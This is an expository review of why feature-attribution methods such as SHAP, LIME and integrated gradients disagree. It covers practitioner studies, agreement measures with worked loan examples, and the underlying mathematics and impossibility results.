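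Explanations that are easy to read can also be easy to over-interpret. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed 200 people four kinds of explanation and tested what they learned from each and what they wrongly read into it. Feature importance scores and pictures of a model's decision boundaries were easy to understand, but were also especially likely to lead people to conclusions the explanations didn't contain. The 2020 survey partly contradicts this, since GAM users found their charts easier than SHAP users did and were also more sceptical when the researchers scrambled them. The GAM charts may have made an implausible ranking easier to notice, but their readers could still draw too much from a plausible one.

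### Experience and caution

In the 2020 survey, people who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately, were less willing to deploy the model, and were less confident that the model and its explanations were reasonable. Kaur and colleagues call the link between experience and confidence strong, but the correlations were −0.27 for the model and −0.17 for the explanations, so experience accounted for only about 7 percent and 3 percent of the variation. The researchers also hadn't planned these analyses in advance. One respondent with two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, while another with four years' experience looked at scrambled charts and saw no warning signs.

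Experience didn't predict which of the 119 practitioners in the 2024 experiment settled for a good-enough answer. But those who had spent more hours with interpretability tools were slightly less likely to pick the wrong answer that stood out on the chart.

The evidence on whether confidence matches accuracy is mixed too. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), a user study of LIME and SHAP, found that participants who felt confident with SHAP tended to answer correctly. With LIME, experienced and confident participants often answered faster than others but scored lower. In the 2020 survey, people who felt they understood the charts read them more accurately (correlation 0.49). But in the 2024 experiment, where the questions required conclusions about the data and the model, people with more correct answers were less sure of them. Data scientists may be better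 at judging how well they can read a chart than at judging what they can safely conclude from it.

Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP charts to explore a model of who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The novices treated SHAP as the truth about the data and returned to its charts to check their answers. The experts formed their own hypotheses and used SHAP, if at all, to check them. Many experts distrusted it because they couldn't tell how it calculated its scores.

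In a quiz afterwards, the novices got 80.9 percent right and the experts 74.2 percent. The groups were small and scores varied widely within each, so the gap could easily be chance, but despite their caution, the experts did not score higher. Nobody in the study was over 30, and the researchers had sorted people mainly by a test of AI knowledge. They had discarded an earlier round of recruits from public forums because most of them knew much less than their test scores suggested and were using generative AI during the sessions. The 2024 experiment also recruited on public forums and relied on people to rate their own experience, so some of its practitioners may have been less experienced than they said.

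The experts' caution sometimes led them to blame SHAP for problems in the data or the model. Several noticed outputs that looked biased by a few unusual records and used SHAP even less as a result. Two of the 12 recognised the real source of the problem, and that the charts had given them a way to find it.

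## Measuring how far explanation methods disagree

A data scientist who doubts a SHAP chart can run LIME on the same prediction and see whether the two match. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for half an hour each. Of these, 22 said they almost always use several explanation methods on one prediction, and 21 said they had often found that the methods disagreed.

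The interviewees worked at three American technology and finance companies, and all of them used post-hoc methods in their daily work. The researchers recruited them through the companies' explainability groups and related mailing lists. Data scientists in general probably see methods disagree less often, if only because many never run a second method.

### What counts as disagreement

The interviewees did not compare the scores themselves. All but one said that raw scores from different methods aren't comparable, since LIME's are the weights in a fitted sum while SHAP's divide up a probability. They looked for four other kinds of conflict:

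- The methods pick out different top features. Twenty-one people called the set of top features the most critical information they use, and they typically look at the top 5 to 10.
- The top features come in a different order (18 people).
- A feature counts towards the prediction in one explanation and against it in the other (19 people).
- Two features of particular interest swap places (16 people). One interviewee often checks whether a loan model treats salary as more important than credit score.

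Another interviewee had seen one method score a bankruptcy as a reason to refuse a loan and a second method score it as a reason not to. This person would have trusted the prediction with the first explanation but not with the second, although the model and the prediction were the same.

### Six measures and a worked example

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures, each of which compares two explanations of the same prediction. Four use only the top-k features, the k features with the largest scores regardless of sign. The other two use any set of features the user chooses, or all of them.

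Suppose two methods, A and B, explain the same loan decision and give these scores:

| Feature | Score from A | Rank in A | Score from B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.40 | 1 | 0.30 | 2 |
| Credit score | −0.30 | 2 | −0.50 | 1 |
| Age | 0.20 | 3 | −0.10 | 4 |
| Debt | 0.10 | 4 | 0.20 | 3 |

With k = 3, A's top features are income, credit score and age, and B's are credit score, income and debt. In the formulas below, n is the number of features compared (four here) and d is the difference between a feature's ranks in A and B.

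| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | (features in both top-k lists) ÷ k | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | (features in both lists with the same rank) ÷ k | 0 |
| Sign agreement | (features in both lists with the same sign) ÷ k | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | (features in both lists with the same sign and rank) ÷ k | 0 |
| Rank correlation | 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)) | 1 − 24/60 = 0.6 |
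| Pairwise rank agreement | (pairs of features in the same order in A and B) ÷ (n(n − 1)/2) | 4/6 |

Income and credit score appear in both top-three lists with the same signs, but they have swapped places, so no feature has the same rank in both. Every feature's rank differs by one, so the squared differences add up to 4. Of the six possible pairs of features, A and B order four the same way and differ over income against credit score and age against debt. All six measures equal 1 when two explanations match perfectly. Rank correlation can fall to −1, which means that one ranking is the reverse of the other. (The formula given for it assumes that no features tie.)

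A feature agreement of 2/3 is the lowest possible value here, because any two lists of three features out of four must share at least two. Rank agreement is 0 even though each shared feature's rank differs by only one place. Krishna and colleagues also tried weighted rank agreement, which gives partial credit for near misses. Each shared feature counts as 1 − (difference in rank)/k, so income and credit score count as 2/3 each, and their total divided by 3 is 0.44.

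Age helps the applicant in A and hurts him in B. A loan officer might find this the most alarming difference, but none of the six results reflects it. Age isn't in B's top three, so sign agreement treats it as a missing feature. Rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement ignore signs when features are ranked by size. The reversal would show up only with k = 4, where feature agreement is 1 and sign agreement is 3/4.

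### Four datasets and six methods

Krishna and colleagues then applied the measures to four real datasets. Two were tables. COMPAS covers 4,937 criminal defendants, with seven facts about each and a risk rating from a commercial program used by judges. German Credit has 20 facts about each of 1,000 loan applicants. Of the other two, one contained sentences from news articles, sorted by topic, and the other contained photographs of objects.

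The researchers trained four kinds of model on the tables: logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability), a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network. They trained an LSTM (an older type of network that reads text word by word) on the news and used a ready-made classifier for the photographs.

The researchers compared LIME, plain gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients, KernelSHAP and SmoothGrad. KernelSHAP estimates SHAP scores by sampling, and SmoothGrad averages the gradients from many slightly altered copies of the input. For methods that rely on sampling, the researchers used enough samples that adding more barely changed the result, so random noise doesn't explain the disagreements.

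On the tabular data, the four gradient-based methods fell into two pairs. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly on every measure, for every model with gradients and every value of k. The first pair calculates slopes and the second calculates contributions, which matches this split.

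For the neural network on COMPAS, most of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for at least some defendants, meaning that features near the top of one method's ranking tended to be near the bottom of the other's. Rank agreement also fell as k, the number of top features compared, rose, so the methods matched better on the few most important features than further down the list.

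Feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement were somewhat higher than the other measures on COMPAS, partly because they are also higher for random lists and rankings. The researchers used the top five of seven features, and two random lists of five would have a feature agreement of 0.71 on average. Two random rankings would have an average pairwise rank agreement of 0.5, a rank agreement of 0.14 and a rank correlation of 0. To judge whether 0.7 is a good result, developers therefore need to know which measure it came from and how many features the model has.

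Methods disagreed more on German Credit than on COMPAS, and Krishna and colleagues suggest that this is because German Credit has more features. Their follow-up on two larger tables, one with 128 features, only partly supports this idea. Disagreement did not change drastically overall, but LIME and KernelSHAP matched the other methods much less well on the largest table. Disagreement for the neural network was similar to or stronger than that for logistic regression, which suggests that complex models are harder to explain consistently.

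On the news sentences, the researchers compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average sentence. Rank agreement and signed rank agreement were mostly below 0.1. The researchers overstate the disagreement when they take this to mean that the methods disagree about more than 90 percent of the top words. If one method's list were another's top ten words moved down one place, with a new word first, the two lists would share 10 of their 11 words but have a rank agreement of 0. Feature agreement between plain gradients and gradient times input was 0.61 on the news, well above the roughly 0.25 expected from random lists. These two methods consistently disagreed on the tables, so a developer can't assume that methods that match on one kind of data will match on another.

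The methods agreed both most and least on the photographs. LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions of each picture, such as the outline of a dog, and their rank correlation was 0.90. The gradient-based methods scored individual pixels, and the rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the scored units matters. It probably does, but they used different methods for regions and for pixels, so the comparison can't separate the effect of unit size from that of the method.

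### Measurements on newer models

Methods that work in similar ways also tend to agree when applied to language models. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared ways of scoring how much each of 116 sparse-autoencoder features contributed to judging whether a text was positive or negative. Integrated gradients and another gradient-based method agreed strongly with each other and moderately with SHAP. The weights of a probe, a small classifier trained on the same features, were largely unrelated to the scores from any of the three methods.

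*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods that trace a language model's output to documents in its training data, using seven models with up to 8 billion parameters. The methods rely on gradients, the model's internal activity, similarity as measured by a separate model, or shared words. Methods that rely on different kinds of information agreed little.

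Agreement among the gradient-based methods depended on how it was measured. For each output, Schoenegger and Roth drew 2,000 random pairs of documents and tested whether one method's scores predicted which document another method would rank higher. These predictions were often right, yet the rank correlations between some of the same methods were negligible. They conclude that methods can agree about the relative importance of individual documents without agreeing on the full ranking.

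That conclusion is probably too generous. For each output, the test fits a weight that turns one method's scores into a guess about the other's ranking, and the weight can be negative. A method that ranked the documents exactly backwards would therefore predict the other one perfectly. If a method matched another on some outputs and reversed its ranking on others, one would expect good predictions and an average correlation near zero.

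Disagreement between methods can also change the outcome of comparing models, a task that many of the practitioners interviewed by Hong and colleagues called essential. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) trained three image classifiers to recognise lung diseases in chest X-rays, and all three were about equally accurate. They made heatmaps at two points in each classifier's training and measured how much the highlighted areas overlapped, to see which classifier's explanations had changed least.

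| Classifier | Overlap with LayerCAM heatmaps | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 looks the most stable with LayerCAM and DenseNet201 with Grad-CAM++, although both methods use gradients. ResNet50V2 came last with both, so Elangovan and Ting overstate the change when they call it a complete reversal. Still, a company selling InceptionV3 to hospitals could report only the LayerCAM figure and make its explanations look more stable than they are.

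Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, found that the choice of attribution method changes which explanation scores best. They gave small Llama models multiple-choice questions and had each model write five explanations of each answer. They then scored each explanation by whether it relied on the same words in the question as the answer did, once using LIME and once using a form of integrated gradients.

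Across 10,880 questions, the two methods ranked the same explanation first about 20 percent of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60 percent. Two random orderings of five explanations would agree just as much, although Admoni and colleagues call this moderate agreement. Training the models to write explanations that scored better with one method did little to improve scores with the other.

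*Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (2024) reports that counterfactual methods also disagree highly with one another, in a study of about 92,000 explanations. Somebody with several methods to choose from could include or leave out almost any feature. A bank that didn't want to tell a customer that his age had counted against him could look for a method that proposed a change in his income instead.

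A language model's explanations of the same decision can also disagree with each other. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026), three models decided whether two records referred to the same thing, then explained their decisions with both feature scores and counterfactuals. ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 often proposed counterfactuals that changed features they had scored low. Claude 4.6's two kinds of explanation matched better. However, one of the models described choosing its counterfactual changes by starting from its highest-scored features, and explanations made this way will tend to match whether or not they are faithful.

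### Agreement and correctness

The six measures compare methods with each other, not with the model, so two methods could match perfectly on all six and both be wrong. LIME and KernelSHAP, for example, both alter parts of the input and record how the output changes. If the bank's network behaves strangely on the altered records, perhaps because they combine facts that never occur together in real life, both methods may give the same misleading scores.

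*XALIGN* (2026) treats agreement as a practical sign that an explanation is robust. It compares LIME, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree-based models. But KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP both calculate Shapley values, so a match between them mainly shows that KernelSHAP took enough samples. Agreement with LIME is better evidence, because LIME calculates its scores differently.

Even a single method can give contradictory explanations when its settings change. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, tested a model that finds floods in satellite radar images. They replaced small patches of each image and measured how the prediction changed. Varying the size or shape of the patches, or what replaced the original pixels, changed which areas seemed important and sometimes produced contradictory maps. Any figure for agreement between two methods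 therefore depends on the settings researchers chose for each.

Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement is informative only when both methods try to calculate the same quantity. A plain gradient and KernelSHAP calculate different quantities, so there's no reason to expect them to match. The paper advises practitioners to first check that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features.

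Disagreement between explanation methods is hard to measure on a model that writes text. Each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so a method might score the words in the user's prompt, the model's own earlier words, or both. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) warns against treating scores for the model's own words as if they showed which parts of the prompt mattered. Two methods that seem to disagree about a chatbot's answer may have scored different sets of words.

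Researchers can also look for faults in a method without comparing it to another. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tests six methods for systematic preferences, partly on artificial sequences of full stops and commas. If a method keeps giving high scores to commas, or to whatever comes first, the method itself may be the cause, though the type of model and the random starting point of its training can also contribute.

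The more direct approach is to test each explanation against the model, for instance by changing the feature it ranks highest and checking whether the prediction changes. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* finds that these tests can also conflict, because they use different comparisons and combine the results differently. For example, a test that changes one feature at a time could favour A's explanation of the loan decision, while a test that changes the top three together could favour B's.

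## Why explanation methods disagree

Explanation methods often disagree because they calculate different quantities. This is easiest to see with a model simple enough to check by hand. Suppose a lender scores customers with the formula f = 10a + b, where a is the share of income a customer saves and b is the number of years since she joined. A customer who saves a tenth of her income and joined five years ago scores 10 × 0.1 + 5 = 6. The methods described earlier give these scores to her two features:

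| Method | Savings (a) | Years (b) | What the scores measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 10 | 1 | How fast f rises with each feature |
| Gradient times input; integrated gradients from (0, 0); SHAP from (0, 0) | 1 | 5 | Each feature's part of the 6 points |
| SHAP from (0, 5) | 1 | 0 | Each feature's part of the 1-point lead over someone who joined five years ago and saves nothing |

Every row is correct, although savings rank first in two of them and years in the other. The last row gives years a score of zero because the two customers have the same number of years, even though the formula uses that feature. The gradient also depends on the units. If the lender measured time in months, its slope would fall from 1 to 1/12, but its contribution would still be 5 points.

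The example also explains why plain gradients matched SmoothGrad in the experiments on tabular data, and why gradient times input matched integrated gradients. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients both average slopes, and a linear model's slopes are the same everywhere, so averaging changes nothing. SmoothGrad returns the plain gradient, (10, 1), and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero returns (1, 5), the same as gradient times input. Neural networks aren't linear, but the methods in each pair still give similar results as long as the slopes don't change much over the region each method covers.

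### The formulas for SHAP and integrated gradients

SHAP scores are Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games. Let n be the number of features and v(S) the model's output when the method knows only the features in the set S and fills in the rest from the reference. The score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The last bracket is the change in output when the method adds feature i. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features there are two orders, so each term counts for half. From the reference (0, 0), the score for savings is ½(1 − 0) + ½(6 − 5) = 1.

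For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that the SHAP formula reduces to wᵢ(xᵢ − average of xᵢ), where wᵢ is the feature's weight. The sign of a SHAP score therefore depends on whether the person is above or below average on that feature. Suppose each past bankruptcy lowers a score by 0.05, and an applicant has one bankruptcy in a reference group that averages two. SHAP gives her bankruptcy +0.05 and the gradient gives it −0.05. Something like this may have happened to the interviewee who saw two methods disagree about whether a bankruptcy counted against an applicant.

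The formula for integrated gradients, with reference x′ and model F, is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The integral is the average slope for feature i as α moves the input in a straight line from the reference to the record. In the example, the slope for savings is always 10, so the score is 0.1 × 10 = 1.

SHAP and integrated gradients can differ on models that aren't linear, even from the same reference. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), which could describe a bank that lends the lower of two limits, one based on income and the other on savings. With an income limit of 1 and a savings limit of 3, the bank lends 1. Integrated gradients starts at (0, 0) and raises both limits in proportion, so the income limit is always lower and gets all the credit, giving (1, 0). SHAP raises one limit at a time and averages over the two possible orders. The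 loan stays at zero until the second limit is raised, so each limit gets all the credit in one order and none in the other, giving (½, ½). Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer to the other.

### Fitting a simple model in a neighbourhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular methods are all versions of one procedure. Each method alters the record at random, and finds the weighted sum g that best matches the model f on the altered copies. In symbols, it chooses the g that minimises the average of ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ), where x₀ is the record, ξ is the random alteration and ℓ is the loss, a measure of the mismatch. The range of alterations is the method's neighbourhood. The methods differ only in their neighbourhood and their loss:

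| Method | How it alters the record | What the weighted sum must match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Adds tiny random amounts | The model's slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Adds larger random amounts | The model's slopes |
| C-LIME, a variant of LIME | Adds larger random amounts | The model's outputs |
| Gradient times input | Shrinks the whole record very slightly | The model's slopes |
| Integrated gradients (from zero) | Shrinks the whole record by anything up to 100 percent | The model's slopes |
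| LIME | Sets some features to zero, favouring copies close to the original | The model's outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Sets some features to zero, with different weights on the copies | The model's outputs |
| Occlusion | Tests features one at a time | The model's outputs |

LIME and KernelSHAP differ only in how much weight they give each altered copy of the input. LIME's designers chose their weights by rule of thumb, while Lundberg and Lee derived the KernelSHAP weights that make the fitted sum reproduce Shapley values. With four features, KernelSHAP gives a weight of 1/4 to a copy that keeps one or three features and 1/8 to a copy that keeps two.

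The best straight-line explanation of a function can depend on the neighbourhood it has to cover. For example, g(x) = 4x − 3x² rises from 0 at x = 0 to a peak of 4/3 at x = 2/3, then falls to 1 at x = 1. The tangent at x = 1 has a slope of −2. It predicts 0.8 at x = 1.1, close to the true value of 0.77, but it predicts 3 at x = 0, where the true value is 0. The line through the points at x = 0 and x = 1 has a slope of +1. It is exact at both points but predicts 1.1 at x = 1.1. The tangent is the better explanation for small changes around x = 1, and the second line is better for comparing x = 1 with x = 0.

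Han and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any weighted sum can achieve across all possible inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least d. Looking for the best explanation therefore makes sense only after choosing a neighbourhood, unless the model is itself a weighted sum, in which case d is zero.

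They tested this with neural networks trained on tables of countries' life expectancy and home-equity credit applications. For 100 records at a time, they altered the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much the prediction changed, since a good method should rank features low only if they hardly matter. When they replaced those features with zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added random noise instead, plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best. The choice of how to alter the features therefore partly determines which methods do best.

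Han and colleagues recommend methods that recover the model's weights when the model is a weighted sum. These are gradients, SmoothGrad or C-LIME for continuous features such as income, and LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion for yes-or-no features. By this standard, (10, 1) is right for the lender's formula and (1, 5) is wrong. That seems too strict, because a customer who asks where her six points came from would want (1, 5). The framework also leaves out some methods, including Grad-CAM++, so it can't explain why two heatmap methods ranked the chest X-ray classifiers differently.

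### What an attribution says about the model's behaviour

Developers often take a positive score to mean that raising the feature would raise the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this doesn't follow for a large class of methods. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the model's output for the record minus its average output over the reference inputs.
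- **Linearity:** if the model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score is the same as it would be if its function were the whole model.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both. When the model has only one feature, completeness alone fixes the score. For g(x) = 4x − 3x² at x = 1, with reference 0, the score must be g(1) − g(0) = +1. Yet raising x to 1.1 lowers the output to 0.77. Two other functions get the same score:

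| Function | Score at x = 1 from reference 0 | Slope at x = 1 | Output at x = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x − 3x² | +1 | −2 | 0.77 |
| x | +1 | +1 | 1.1 |
| 2x or 1, whichever is smaller | +1 | 0 | 1 |

A developer who knows only that the score is +1 can't tell whether raising x will lower the output, raise it or leave it alone.

The theorem extends this to models with many features. Suppose a developer uses an attribution, with any rule she likes, to tell apart two kinds of behaviour near a record, such as rising and falling. Let p be the lowest probability that her rule is right across all models that rise, and q the lowest across all models that fall. For any complete and linear method, p + q is at most 1. She could do as well by tossing a coin (½ + ½) or always answering "rising" (1 + 0).

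The proof needs two assumptions. Some of the reference inputs must lie outside the range where the developer wants to know the model's behaviour, though a single training example there is enough. The type of model must also be able to fit any curve inside that range and straight-line pieces outside it, as ordinary neural networks can. Then, whatever the model does near the record, it could be changed outside that range to give the attribution any chosen value while its behaviour near the record stayed the same.

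The theorem concerns the least favourable models in a broad class, so it doesn't show that SHAP does no better than chance on the networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues address this in two ways. They prove that for random curves of the form axⁿ − x, under certain conditions on the reference, the sign of the score is the opposite of the slope's sign between 25 and 50 percent of the time. They also trained small neural networks on five tables and three sets of images, then moved one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range to see what the networks really did. For almost every dataset, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing, both at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and at spotting features that hardly affected it. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but on the images every method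 was close to chance. (The LIME in these experiments added random amounts to the record, so it was closer to C-LIME.)

The experiments are weaker evidence against SHAP than they seem. To predict whether raising a feature would help, Bilodeau and colleagues checked only whether its score was above a threshold, as they say published applications do. But even if raising a feature always helps in a linear model, SHAP gives it a negative score when its value is below average. Their rule would therefore do about as well as chance on a linear model, although a developer could find the exact slope by dividing the score by the feature's distance from its average. This probably explains why integrated gradients did better when the reference was each feature's minimum value, since no record can be below the minimum. The theorem still holds because it covers every possible rule.

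One of their examples also fits the theorem only loosely. A study of cancer trials took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's measured result. A zero score doesn't guarantee this, since positive and negative effects can cancel. But the theorem requires features with more than a few possible values, and a criterion is either applied or not.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that scores from complete and linear methods don't support reliable inferences about how the model behaves near the input being explained. Later papers sometimes misreport this result. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, write that completeness and linearity can't coexist, but SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the result as a proof that no method can meet a small set of reasonable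 requirements.

Their remedy is to state the task precisely and then query the model. To find out whether a feature matters within some distance δ of a record, a developer can try n random values in that range and conclude that it matters if the output ever changes by more than ε. If the output can never change more than L times as fast as the feature, she will never raise a false alarm, and she will detect a feature that matters with a probability of at least

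1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give her a 92 percent chance. The number of queries she needs grows very quickly when features can act together. For ten features at once, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that she would need about 20,000 queries for a chance above 90 percent. Many practical questions take fewer queries. To learn whether an extra $5,000 of income would get an applicant a loan, the bank only has to change the income in the applicant's record and run the network again.

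Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients always detect whether a feature matters over a small enough distance, but the developer doesn't know how small that distance must be. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if learning it makes the set of models that could have produced the prediction less complex, as measured by how well functions in the set can fit random noise. If the model could be any differentiable function, its gradient is not informative, because the function could turn sharply just beyond the record. SHAP scores are not informative if the model could be any decision tree. Both become informative if the developer also knows that the model is simple enough, for example that its slopes and curvature are small or that its trees are shallow. Explanations can also become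 informative if they come with a guarantee that they hold throughout a region around the record.

### Interactions between features

Methods also disagree when the effect of one feature depends on another. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) uses the model f = 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄, in which X₂ and X₃ are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and X₁ averages zero. For a record in which all four features equal 1, the product 3X₁X₂ adds 3 points.

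A method that adds X₁ on its own assigns zero points to X₁, because X₂ is unknown and the two possible effects cancel out. A method that starts with the full record and removes X₁ assigns 3 points to X₁, because the whole product disappears. SHAP assigns 1.5 points each to X₁ and X₂. The product contributes 3 points in all three cases, and the methods differ only in how they divide those points between X₁ and X₂.

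Herbinger and colleagues reduce such conflicts by splitting the data into regions. When X₂ = 1, the product is 3X₁, and all three methods give X₁ a score of 3. Their program searches for such splits. They tested it on a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals, where the effect of the hour depends on whether it is a working day. They compared two kinds of plot of the hour's effect, one that includes interactions and one that averages them out. One level of splitting left 30 percent of the original disagreement between the two, and three levels left 4 percent. Three levels can produce eight regions, each with its own explanation, and Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that models whose effects change smoothly may need too many regions to be readable.

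Interactions can also mislead people who compare SHAP scores across records. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) plot SHAP scores from a heart disease model for a patient and 50 similar people. The scores rise with age, so a doctor might conclude that the model would predict a higher risk if the patient were older. When the researchers raised only his age in the model, the predicted risk fell. The scores of his other features had also changed, and the age plot doesn't show them. The plot is guaranteed to match the model's behaviour only if the model is additive, like a GAM without terms for pairs of features. Their proposed card adds two lines to the plot, showing the largest and smallest changes in the prediction when the researchers vary age for each person in the group. If the lines are far apart, the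 doctor knows not to use the plot to judge how a patient's predicted risk would change with age.

### Filling in absent features

To calculate v(S), a method needs values for the features outside S, and there are two common ways to choose them. The marginal approach takes them from other records, whether or not those records match the values of the features in S. The conditional approach takes them only from records that match. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP conditionally but approximated it by assuming that features are independent, which leads to the marginal approach. The standard SHAP software also uses the marginal approach.

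In Herbinger and colleagues' model, X₄ tends to be close to X₃. When X₄ = 1, the marginal approach gives it 2 points, from the term 2X₄. The conditional approach gives it about 2.76, because when X₄ is 1, X₃ is likely to be 1 too.

The difference is largest when one feature copies another. Suppose a bank's model uses income and ignores a second column that duplicates it. The marginal approach gives all the credit to income. Conditional SHAP gives half to each column, because either one is enough to predict the output. A developer who wants to know which column the model uses should use the marginal scores, but these can depend on how the model treats records that could never exist, such as a person whose two income figures differ. An auditor who wants to know whether a column could stand in for income might prefer the conditional scores.

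The choice of reference can change a score's sign even when nothing else changes. For g(x) = 4x − 3x² at x = 1, the score is +1 from reference 0, zero from reference 1/3 and −1/3 from reference 2/3. In image models, developers often use a black picture as the reference for integrated gradients. The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) in the formula is then zero for every black pixel, so a black object gets no credit even if the classifier depends on it. Schlegel and Hänsch, whose flood maps changed with the size and shape of the patches, point out that replacement values can also have a physical meaning. The grey square that researchers often paste over photographs may create artefacts in radar images, and the model may react to those instead of to the missing part of the scene.

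### Equally good models with different reasons

Explanations can also conflict when the method and its settings stay the same, because two models can reach the same answers in different ways. If two columns always contain the same value, one model can use the first column and an otherwise identical model can use the second. Their predictions will match for every real customer, but marginal SHAP will correctly attribute those predictions to different columns.

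*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how often models that make the same prediction have different explanations. The study trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets and kept the cases in which all five gave the same yes-or-no answer. It then made 93,510 pairwise comparisons of the models' SHAP feature rankings. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4 percent of the comparisons, and in 76.8 percent the models' top three features differed by at least one. The rank correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression.

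The disagreement is partly mathematical. A logistic regression without added terms can't represent interactions between features, so its SHAP scores can't reflect them. A tree can represent interactions by splitting on one feature and then on another. On the 1994 census data that Kaur and colleagues used, the tree-based model's top features were usually marital status, relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression's were education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination might investigate the logistic regression and pass the tree-based model, even though both made the same predictions for the people compared.

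The 76.8 percent figure makes the disagreement sound worse than it is. With ten features, two random top-three lists would differ by at least one feature 99 percent of the time and share none 29 percent of the time. The models' lists shared none only 8 percent of the time, so they overlapped far more than chance would produce. The models were also less alike than the study's term "prediction-equivalent" suggests, because one might give a person a 51 percent chance of a high income and another 99 percent, and both would count as "yes". The study also used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression, which may account for some of the disagreement.

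Thackshanaramana argues that the type of model causes the disagreement, because retraining the same type with another random seed (the number that sets a program's random choices) gave identical rankings, with a correlation of exactly 1.000. A perfect correlation suggests that the seed had no effect and the program built the same model twice. In another of the study's experiments, 34.4 percent of the comparisons between two neural networks had a rank correlation below 0.5, so chance in training can matter as well as the type of model.

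Caraker and colleagues studied that second cause. They surveyed 77 public datasets and found that SHAP rankings were unstable across retraining in 68 percent of them. Strongly correlated features, such as income and the ratio of debt to income, are especially likely to change order. Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking of such features can be complete, stable across retraining and faithful to every model, because two equally good models may rank the features in opposite orders. They suggest averaging the scores from 25 or more retrained models, which gives interchangeable features nearly equal scores. The averages are useful for learning what the data support, but they don't explain the decision of the single model a bank used to refuse an applicant.

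### Telling a real error from an apparent one

Most of the conflicts above are only apparent. The scores (10, 1) and (1, 5) look contradictory until the developer knows that one gives slopes and the other gives contributions. Two methods that calculate the same quantity can also differ if they use different references or fill in absent features differently.

When all of those match, a disagreement means something has gone wrong. KernelSHAP and a version of TreeSHAP that fills in features the same way should give the same scores, apart from sampling error. If they don't, KernelSHAP may have used too few samples, or one program may be explaining a probability and the other log-odds. LIME can be wrong in a similar way. Han and colleagues note that its implementations don't seem to test the fitted sum on fresh altered copies, so the sum may match the few copies it was fitted to but not others.

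Completeness provides another check, because the scores that SHAP and integrated gradients give the lender's customer must add up to 6 when the reference is (0, 0). If a program returns (1, 4), it has either made a mistake or used a different reference, such as (0, 1). The check can't catch every error, because a program that swapped the two columns would return (5, 1), which also adds up to 6.

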